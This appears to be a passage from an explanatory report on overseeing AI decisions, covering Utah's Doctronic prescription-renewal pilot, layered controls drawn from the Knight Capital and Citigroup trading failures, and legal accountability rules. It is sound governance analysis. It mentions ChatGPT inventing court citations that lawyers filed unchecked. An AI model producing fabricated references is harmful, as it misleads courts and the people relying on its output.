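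These are reasonable points, but two of the memo's other arguments are weaker. First, it says the approved list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it proposes requiring current laboratory values for some blood thinners on the list, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Second, the memo points out that a physician reviews every renewal in phase one. That protection ends with phase one, and even during that phase the physician may lack a needed test result.

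Rare serious harms are harder still to detect. If one renewal in 2,000 causes serious harm, a series of 1,250 renewals has a 54% chance of containing no such case. At that rate, a service issuing 100,000 renewals a year would seriously harm about 50 patients annually. Physicians who review a decision soon after it is made also can't see effects that take months to appear. Finding these harms requires following up patients, for example by checking later hospital admissions, as well as rereading the AI's decisions.

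### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot pending further discussion. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

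The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician was approving every renewal, that reviewers assessed the risk of each disagreement, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The state could also modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Officials offered to review the data with the board, and the two sides later formed a working group.

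Physicians were still approving every renewal, so the reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger. But it does not adequately address the board's broader objection, which applies mainly to the phases when physicians stop approving every renewal. The American College of Physicians acknowledged the review in phase one but objected to any plan for AI to approve renewals without a physician's review at the time.

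A full reassessment at every refill may also be too high a standard. The state's memo describes ordinary practices where a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. A fair test would compare Doctronic's renewals with those clinicians' renewals, using the same patients' full records. If the AI made fewer serious errors, the board's description of good practice would not justify keeping the existing system.

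### Conditions for a sound handover

Utah's agreements contain only some of the safeguards that a firm would need to relax approval safely:

| Condition | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds set in advance | Measures named, but no numbers | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Independent reviewers | Not required; the state later added volunteers | None in the state's summary |
| Trigger for returning to full approval | None; the state can intervene or cancel | None in the state's summary |
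| Fresh start after a model change | None | None in the state's summary |

Thresholds have to be set before the results are known, because everyone involved can be tempted to accept whatever results they get. Doctronic's agreement lists as a benchmark the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, but does not specify what rate is good enough. At either 91% or 97%, the company could argue for moving on and the board could argue for stopping, and neither would be breaking the agreement. A threshold should also specify what counts as a disagreement and apply separately to high-risk medicines.

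Reviewers' independence from the company matters because the company saves money when its physicians stop reviewing every case. Ten volunteers chosen by the state have less reason to be lenient, though they may have little time. Utah seems to be moving toward independent review. It approved three more health pilots in October 2026 (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*), and the local station FOX 13 reported that the launch also included outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

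Independent reviewers should judge each case before they see the AI's decision. Some should also have the patient's full record, so they can find errors caused by missing information. These cases could come from patients who agree to share their records, though they may differ from patients who decline.

A trigger is a set number of errors in a sample that prompts a decision, such as a return to full approval. Suppose Doctronic reaches phase three and issues 1,000 renewals a month, of which physicians review 100. The state could require full approval again if the physicians find four or more errors in a month. If the true error rate stayed at 1%, this would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, it would happen in about 74% of months. But if the rate rose only to 2%, it would happen in about 14% of months, so the state should also add up the results over several months.

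A percentage sample can be far too small when there are few cases. Doctronic completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or fewer than 67 a month, so a 5–10% sample would contain between three and seven cases a month. The agreement should set a minimum number of cases as well as a percentage. A single serious injury should also be enough to bring back approval of every renewal for the medicine involved while someone investigates.

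Utah can end Doctronic's agreement at any time, for any reason. That power is broader than a trigger but less dependable, because officials have to notice the problem and agree that it is serious. Cancelling a public pilot is also a bigger step than restoring approval for one group of medicines. As a milder option, the agreement lets the Office demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations.

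Every phase relies on patients using the same system that physicians tested. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates and training on clinical outcomes, but none of these changes restarts the count. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests that physicians thought it had escalated too cautiously. Those requests are about 9% of all cases if the five-month figures hold. They may be harder than the cases the AI already approves, so its past agreement rate would be a poor guide to how well it handles them.

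Starting again from zero after every small update would make later review almost impossible to reach. An easier test is to run the new version on stored requests and have physicians examine every case where the decision changes. If 60 decisions out of 1,000 change, they need to read only those 60 to compare the two versions. This works for a new approval threshold, because the patients' answers stay the same. If the new version asks different questions, the stored answers no longer show how patients would respond, and physicians should return to approving its renewals before they go out.

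## What do failures in automated trading show about layered controls?

In August 2012 a software fault at Knight Capital, a US broker, ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker typed a number into the wrong field and set off $1.4 billion of unwanted share sales. Both cases involved conventional software and human error, not AI. They are relevant to AI because trading firms have long had to check automated actions before, during and after they take effect, and regulators have published detailed accounts of how those checks failed.

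### The rules on automated trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. They must block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must also block duplicate orders and orders with an erroneous price or size.

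The broker must keep these limits under its own direct and exclusive control, so it can't rely on a customer's checks alone. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception for some regulatory checks. A broker may assign these to a client that is also a broker, if the client is better placed to carry them out and isn't trading for its own account. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

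In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing a separate rule that protects the best prices quoted on other exchanges, with comments due by 17 August, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) notes that the proposal would also make conforming amendments to Rule 15c3-5. These would adjust that rule's references to the repealed rule and leave its limits on orders in place.

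The EU's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. The UK kept a copy when it left the EU. RTS 6 sets duties for each stage of trading:

| Timing | Main duties under RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| Before an order reaches the market | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages; automatic shutdown of a strategy after a set number of repetitions |
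| During trading | Monitoring by the trader and by an independent risk team, with alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | A kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders |
| After a trade | Continuous measurement of the firm's exposure; comparison of its own records with those of exchanges and brokers |
| Every year | Self-assessment and a validation report; stress tests at twice the highest volumes of the past six months |

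A firm can still send an order that a limit has blocked, but only as a temporary exception for a specific trade. The risk team has to verify the exception and a designated person has to authorise it. The European Commission also requires a review before any material change to a live trading system.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, addressed AI in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). ESMA notes that RTS 6 does not specifically mention AI, but that some firms now use deep learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. It expects firms to account for the risks of such signals when they set their limits. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

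These rules still apply when a trader approves an order, because ESMA counts a trade as algorithmic if an algorithm set the order's price, timing or quantity. The EU's AI Act does not class AI-based trading as high-risk, though the EU reviews its list of high-risk uses every year. In the United States, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC to explain its view of AI agents that trade on retail platforms, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

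### Knight Capital, August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, an old function in Knight's order router. The router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped once the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If anyone had switched Power Peg back on after that, it would have kept sending child orders indefinitely.

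In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74.

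| Layer | Information available | What happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation of the new code | The list of eight servers | The technician updated seven | Nobody checked the work, and no procedure required it |
| Automatic e-mails from 8:01 a.m. | An error, "Power Peg disabled", that named the router | Staff received 97 e-mails before the market opened at 9:30 | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted |
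| Checks before the router | 212 genuine customer orders | The orders passed, correctly | The fault arose later, inside the router |
| Price limit in the router | Each parent order's price | It did not apply to these orders, which arrived before the opening | Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected the unmatched trades | The growing position | Orders continued | Knight had not linked the limit to order entry |
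| Position monitor | Large positions soon after the opening | Senior staff noticed them | The screen showed no limits, gave no alerts and lagged at high volume |
| Emergency response | Millions of unexplained orders | Staff removed the new code from the seven working servers | Power Peg then ran on those servers too |

The most expensive gap was probably that the account limit was not linked to an automatic stop. The exact limit mattered much less than whether reaching it stopped the orders. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in about 2,700 seconds, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have halted the router within about a second. A $100 million limit would have halted it in about 40 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses had stayed in proportion to positions.

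Knight's attempted repair shows why a firm should be able to stop a system before understanding the fault. Knight went back to the previous version of the program, which is often sensible, but that version contained the fault and the incoming orders still carried the setting that triggered it. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the router from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

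Rule 15c3-5 had already applied to Knight for about a year. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls, but they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight desk had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others could also send erroneous orders.

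The chief executive's certificate, signed in March 2012, was also defective. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepts that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Better wording would not have stopped the router, since eight senior employees had also signed statements and all of them believed Knight was compliant. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the agency's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

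### Citigroup, May 2022

Two UK regulators investigated Citigroup's error. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through the bank's systems, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds the history of earlier warnings.

On the morning of 2 May, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's order. The trader's usual spreadsheet tool was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into the order system and typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system treated this as 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,700. It created sell orders for 349 stocks worth a total of $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

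The trader did check the total, but in a field that relied on a price feed that was down. The system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

| Layer | Information available | What happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system | The value and number of shares in each order | They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion | No hard block covered the basket's total value |
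| Soft warnings | Orders that were large in value or compared with normal trading | The trader overrode all of them with one click | The pop-up listed 711 messages but showed only 18 without scrolling |
| Final confirmation | The remaining total of about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" | The correct figure was on the screen, but the trader did not act on it |
| Entry to the trading system | Missing data and closed markets | The system rejected seven orders worth $7 billion | The other 284, worth $189 billion, went ahead |
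| Automatic suspensions | Price moves and the rate of orders | They suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | 42 orders continued |
| Desk covering for absent colleagues | 284 alerts about large orders, within six seconds | Staff searched the news for the cause of the market's fall | Nobody escalated the alerts |
| Independent monitoring team | 8 of 234 suspension alerts | It e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31 | Its software had filtered out the other 226 |
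| The trader's own risk screen | An unexpected and growing short position at 09:07 | The trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30 | The bank had already sold $1.4 billion of shares |

Subtracting the suspended orders from the $189 billion leaves $26 billion, but the FCA gives $24.6 billion for the 42 orders that continued. The difference equals the $1.4 billion already sold, although the FCA does not explain the discrepancy in its notice.

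The automated controls held back about $418 billion, or 94% of the mistaken basket by value. The trading algorithm also spread its sales over the day to follow normal trading volumes, so the bank had sold only 0.3% of the basket when the trader cancelled it. But because the original error was thousands of times too large, even that 0.3% was about 24 times what the trader intended to sell. One European index fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

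The main hard block limited each order to $2 billion. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most passed. In principle, 349 orders just under the limit could have totalled nearly $700 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the bank had never extended it to London. According to the FCA, that block would have cancelled the whole basket. So would a limit based on each stock's normal trading volume, which the bank already applied to orders that took a different route to the market.

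One missing price feed also weakened two layers that looked separate but both depended on it. Without the feed, the system showed the misleading −58,000,000 and could not calculate the basket's total value. The soft warning about that total, at the bottom of the 711 messages, was therefore only a notice that it could not be found.

Monitoring could have limited the damage. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares, at an average of about $100 million a minute. At that rate, it would have sold only about $100 million if the covering desk had acted on the first alerts and cancelled the basket within a minute. That desk normally watched clients' orders rather than those of the bank's own traders, and had begun covering eight minutes before the error. The independent team sent an e-mail, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

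In 2020 the bank's internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft limits. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, staff had raised the price move that suspends trading in a stock from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the new limit until after the error. In 2021 the bank switched off a check that duplicated an earlier one, and a software bug also disabled the control against repeated orders. The system generated more than a million orders in one stock before staff stopped it. The monitoring teams received no alert because the control that would have raised it was off.

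The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that the bank had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. The two regulators fined the bank a total of about £61.6 million. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block for baskets, cut the limit for single orders to $250 million and returned the price-move limit to 5%.

### Which lessons carry over to AI outputs?

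Both accounts come from enforcement cases, so they show how layered controls can fail but not how many erroneous orders the same controls had stopped on other days. Still, several of the failures had little to do with trading and could easily happen in a bank or hospital that uses AI.

A firm should place its final check after the last step that can change an output. Knight's checks came before the router, which created the error. If the mortgage bank recalculates the payment in a draft and a second AI model then rewrites the letter in plainer English, the bank has to check the rewritten version too. ESMA addresses this problem in trading with limits on parent orders, child orders and the running total of child orders, so that a loop cannot trade more than the customer asked for.

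Citigroup's missing basket limit shows that firms need limits on totals as well as on single outputs. Releasing outputs slowly also helps, because it gives people time to notice a fault. The mortgage bank could release the first letters from a new version of its system in small daily batches, much as Citigroup's algorithm happened to spread its sales over the day.

Any screen that lets an employee approve 40 drafts with one click closely resembles Citigroup's pop-up. Hospital staff override most infusion-pump warnings, and the Citigroup trader had even less reason to read each message. ESMA recommends that a soft warning require active input, such as retyping the order's details. Similarly, the mortgage bank could ask the employee to enter the new monthly payment before approving a letter. Retyping takes time, so this is practical only if there are few warnings.

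If a check lacks the data it needs, the safe default is to hold the output. Citigroup's trading system rejected seven orders for this reason, while the order system substituted a price of −1 and continued. An AI system that cannot open a patient's allergy record should likewise stop or escalate rather than treat the record as empty.

Alerts are useful only if someone has the duty and the power to act on them. Knight's e-mails and Citigroup's 284 alerts arrived early enough to act on. A hospital that monitors an AI tool should decide in advance who can switch it off, including during holidays, and rehearse switching it off.

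### Where the comparison fails

An order for $444 billion is wrong whatever the trader's reasons, so a simple limit can catch it without any knowledge of the client or the market. Hospitals can set similar hard limits on doses, and banks can set them on payments, but a limit can't check whether a diagnosis or a piece of advice is right. If an AI system wrongly reports that a scan shows no cancer, the report looks the same as thousands of correct ones, and only someone who reads the scan well can tell the difference.

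Even when outputs are numbers, limits mainly catch extreme errors. If the Citigroup trader had entered $580 million instead of $58 million, the order would have triggered a soft warning but not the $4 billion hard block that the bank later added. The £990 monthly payment in the mortgage letter was only £20 too low, so it would have passed any plausible limit.

Trading errors also show up much faster. A broker can compare its orders with its customers' instructions and its positions with its limits within seconds. The Citigroup trader found the mistake after 11 minutes because a running total had the wrong sign. A hospital has no such total for missed cancers, and may learn of one only when the patient returns months later. Knight's fault also produced a sudden surge of activity, but an AI system can misread one scan in 100 for years without changing the number of reports, so alarms based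 on volume would miss the errors.

A kill function is less useful for diagnoses than for trades. In trading, it cancels orders that have not yet been executed, and the firm can usually sell or buy back the rest at a loss it can calculate. A hospital that switches off a faulty AI tool protects its next patients but cannot undo the treatment that earlier patients received or missed. It also needs another way to read the waiting scans. RTS 6 addresses a similar problem in markets by requiring firms to be able to shut down their algorithms without causing disorder and to have other arrangements for managing their open orders and positions.

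## Who is responsible for an error that passes every layer?

The mortgage bank's validation team, its software and one of its employees all missed the fault behind the £990 letter. Responsibility for that letter can mean operating the control that failed, answering to the regulator for the failure, or compensating the borrower.

The employee operated the last check. The bank answers to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and the senior manager in charge of mortgage lending may too. The bank also owes the borrower any compensation, and if it refuses, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order it to pay. If another company supplied the AI model, their contract may require that company to pay the bank, but it normally doesn't require it to pay the borrower.

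### The three lines of defence

Many financial firms divide control work among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes how this can work for AI in the June consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The mortgage bank might apply it like this:

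| Line | Role | Work on the letter system |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Assesses and controls the risks of its own AI | Runs the software check, employs the staff who approve drafts |
| Risk and compliance | Assesses those risks independently and tracks them across the firm | Validates the system, monitors drift, can refuse a launch |
| Internal audit | Gives independent assurance | Tests whether the approvals, samples and monitoring actually happen |

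Under the three lines of defence model, only the business's own controls may check a given letter, even though the name suggests three chances to stop each error. Risk staff look at the system as a whole, and auditors may visit the department once a year.

The quality team that samples sent letters could report to either the business or compliance. If it reports to the head of lending, whose bonus depends on fast replies, it has less reason to look hard for mistakes. The FSB draft calls for testing, risk management and audit to be separate from development, and for live systems to be monitored by staff who did not design them.

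Independent checks are of little use if nobody has to act on the findings. For example, Citigroup's auditors warned about unmonitored overrides two years before its trading error.

### Senior managers in the UK

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named individuals answerable for parts of a financial firm. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must file a statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can take action against a manager if it shows that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity and did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A manager who took those steps can therefore avoid punishment for an error that happened anyway.

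At the mortgage bank, the head of lending would probably answer for the software check and the approvals, the chief risk officer for validation and monitoring, and the head of internal audit for the audit. The £990 letter exposed a weakness common to all of these. The validation team had tested the system on borrowers from the relief scheme, and the lending department then used it for others. The head of lending and the chief risk officer could each argue that the other should have noticed. The bank can avoid this by making one senior manager answerable for the letter system from launch to retirement, including the handovers between departments.

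A case that predates the spread of generative AI shows what "reasonable steps" can mean when a supplier is involved. In 2018 the UK bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the platform. Abarca did not cause the technical faults himself, but he accepted the supplier's assurances without enough evidence.

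UK regulators do not plan separate AI rules for finance. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they think the senior managers regime, the Consumer Duty (which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers) and the rules on model risk and outsourcing already cover AI. Firms have found it hard to work out how these rules apply to AI. On 19 October 2026 the FCA responded with *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, industry contact and AI testing schemes.

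The examples cover consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reproduces an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The analysis advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and to keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

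Enforcement may give managers a clearer answer. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has detected failings at more than 200 firms and lawyers expect it to respond with both supervision and enforcement. A penalty against a named manager would show what counts as reasonable steps for an AI system much better than general examples can.

### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

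The EU's AI Act assigns duties by a company's role instead of naming individual managers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its work. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness.

| Article | Who | Main duty | Related layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify, test for and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Validation |
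| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and interrupt it | Human oversight |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system | Human oversight and monitoring |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance after launch | Monitoring |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Post-action review |

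Suppose a lender in Dublin buys a credit-scoring system. The vendor has to build in a way for staff to reject a score, and the lender has to find people who can do so sensibly. Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires these people to have competence, training, authority and support. The vendor's override button meets only part of the requirement, because the lender also has to give staff time to use it.

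Suppose the lender's staff notice that the system refuses far more applicants from one ethnic group, and that the applicants' incomes and debts do not explain the difference. If staff have reason to think the system presents a risk to people's rights, Article 26, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the lender to stop using it and to tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. If the lender identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. The provider generally has 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, and less time if someone has died.

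This division fits what each company can see. The provider can compare results from many lenders but can't see an individual applicant's file, while the lender has the file but can't examine the model. The division also creates a risk that each company will wait for the other to act, especially if the lender attributes a pattern to a fault in the model and the provider attributes it to the lender's data.

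Two rules change the division of duties. A lender that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties. A financial institution can meet the duty to monitor by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes. The Austrian regulator RTR also notes this provision in *Deployer obligations*.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it and appeared in the Official Journal only nine days before that deadline. As of December 2026, the dates set out in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October, are:

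| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III), such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones the sections that contain Articles 9, 14 and 26 but does not mention Articles 72 and 73. The duties in those two articles, to monitor and to report incidents, have therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the main rules defining those systems are in a postponed section. As a result, a provider of credit-scoring software probably has little to do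 under either article until December 2027.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect, even if nobody was careless. The AI Act itself gives injured people no right to compensation. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so a patient injured by defective diagnostic software could claim under it, but a borrower misled about her payments could not.

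### Answering for a vendor's model

Much of the AI that firms are responsible for comes from third parties. A Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A bank may know little about how a vendor trained its model, and the vendor may change the model without telling the bank. In its October examples, the FCA warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

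The FSB draft says financial institutions remain accountable for the results of AI they did not build. It describes banks that put a vendor's AI through the same controls as their own and add steps where they can't see inside it. They ask vendors for standard disclosures, read release notes to find AI features nobody has approved, and write contracts that require notice of changes. If a vendor won't provide enough information, a bank can test the system more before launch, restrict it to low-risk work, or have people check more of its outputs. If none of this reduces the risk enough, the bank may have to do without the system.

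According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version, published on 15 October 2026, contains 12 voluntary practices and includes more on third-party risk, documentation and AI agents. Because the practices are voluntary, a bank that ignores them breaks no FSB rule, though a national regulator could still ask why it ignored them.

A bank can check for unannounced changes to a model without seeing inside it. Suppose the mortgage bank runs 150 stored requests through its letter system every night and compares the drafts with known correct answers. If an update makes the system wrong on 2% of requests like these, the chance of at least one error that night is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. But if every stored request came from a borrower on the relief scheme, the test would not cover letters to other borrowers.

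A contract can shift some of the cost of an error to the vendor. Suppose a vendor's update puts the wrong payment amounts in letters to 3,000 borrowers, and correcting each case costs the bank £400, or £1.2 million in total. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to £150,000, the bank pays the other £1.05 million. Even if the vendor repaid everything, the bank would still have its duties to the FCA and the borrowers.

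A smaller bank may be unable to negotiate better terms with a large AI company. Holding the bank responsible is still reasonable, because it chose to use the system and the borrower did not. But the bank can't repair a fault it can't see, so holding it responsible does not by itself put pressure on the company best placed to fix the model. Incident-reporting duties on providers, such as those in the EU's AI Act, address part of that problem.

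### Is it enough for someone to be accountable overall?

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Bank of England and FSB officials suggested in May 2026 that retaining overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop.

The evidence on how often reviewers miss errors supports making a manager answer for the total number of wrong letters, because that manager can choose whichever control works best. At the mortgage bank, software that recalculated payments would stop more wrong letters than a second reader, so a rule requiring a human reader could lead the bank to choose the weaker control.

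Others want a named professional to decide each case, as California requires for denials of care and the American College of Physicians wants for prescription renewals. Unlike a senior manager who has never seen the patient's file, a clinician can ask a question that the system's designers did not foresee and gives the patient a specific person whose judgement they can challenge.

These positions concern different failures, so they conflict less than they seem to. Overall accountability gives someone a reason to repair a system that makes the same mistake thousands of times. Individual approval can catch a mistake that depends on the facts of one case, if the reviewer has those facts. The officials' view is strongest for payments that software can recalculate and weakest for decisions that depend on a patient's history. In either case, someone senior has to be accountable for whether the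 reviewers had the time and information to do the job.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In one of Elish's examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators received much of the blame even though a light on the control panel had led them to think a stuck-open valve was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve.

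The mortgage employee is in a similar position. His name is on the approval, but he did not choose the model, the validation cases or the number of letters he had to read that day. The loan record in front of him also showed the wrong figure.

An experiment by Awad and colleagues (2020) suggests that outsiders judge people more harshly than machines in some cases. Participants read about fatal crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the person more.

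One reply to Elish is that blame and liability often fall on different people. Employers usually have to pay for their staff's mistakes at work, and regulators penalised the firms after the trading failures at Knight Capital and Citigroup. This makes the problem less serious for a bank clerk than for a physician or lawyer, who can lose a personal licence. But a firm can still dismiss the clerk, and may then decide that it has dealt with the cause.

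A second reply is that reviewers should bear some responsibility, because a reviewer who is never held responsible has little reason to read carefully. That is fair as long as the responsibility matches the reviewer's control. Reviewers should answer for an error if a competent person with the same information, time and authority would have caught it. An employee who approves a letter with the wrong borrower's name on it should therefore bear some responsibility. The employee who approved the £990 probably should not, unless the bank had taught him that interest builds up during a payment pause.

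Senior manager rules are a third response, because they move accountability towards the people who set the working conditions. They could also create a crumple zone higher up, if a manager is blamed for a vendor's model that nobody at the bank can inspect. The reasonable-steps test helps protect managers from this, because those who demanded evidence, tested the system and limited its use have a good defence.

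Loring and Baptista (2026), in *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One*, distinguish a written promise of human review from the arrangements that make the review work and the evidence that it happened. A reviewer may have the formal right to reject an output but have several hundred to clear by the end of the day. An approval record shows that someone clicked a button, but not what information they had or why they agreed. If a bank keeps only such records, an error will look like the employee's fault even when the workload caused it.

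### Court rulings and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

A promise of human review can become a legal duty. Families of Medicare patients sued the US insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off payment for care after hospital stays. The insurance documents stated that clinical staff and physicians made these decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims because Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claim for breach of contract to proceed. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. If they are, the insurer breached the contract by omitting the human review, even if the algorithm was accurate.

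A company can also face a penalty for failing to test its AI system. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged, among other things, that it had not tested its AI lending models for unfair effects on different groups. This allegation concerned validation and monitoring of the whole system, so the settlement did not depend on whether an employee had mishandled a particular application.

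Courts have been strictest with lawyers who file AI-generated text without checking it. In *Ayinde*, decided in June 2025, the High Court in London considered two such cases together. In one, a solicitor relied on his client's AI-assisted research and submitted 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures against such errors, and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had done so.

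A month later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from a case over citations that ChatGPT had invented. One had added the citations, and the others had put their names to the filings without checking them. The judge found that their firm had acted reasonably to prevent such misuse and did not sanction it.

Anyone can look up whether a case exists, and the lawyers had full control over that check, so these rulings are poor examples of a moral crumple zone. They are also a poor guide to how a court would treat a reviewer who lacked the information to find an error.

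### A wrong prescription renewal

Suppose Utah's Doctronic pilot has reached its last phase, in which physicians review only a sample of renewals afterwards. As in the earlier example, the AI renews metformin for a patient who doesn't know that her latest blood test shows her kidneys are failing. She becomes seriously ill.

When a physician makes such a mistake, there is a named clinician with a licence, a licensing board and an insurer. Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, count five parties to an automated renewal, as Nonalgorithmic reports. In this invented case, each could have helped to prevent the harm, and each has an answer:

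| Party | What it could have done | Its likely answer |
|---|---|---|
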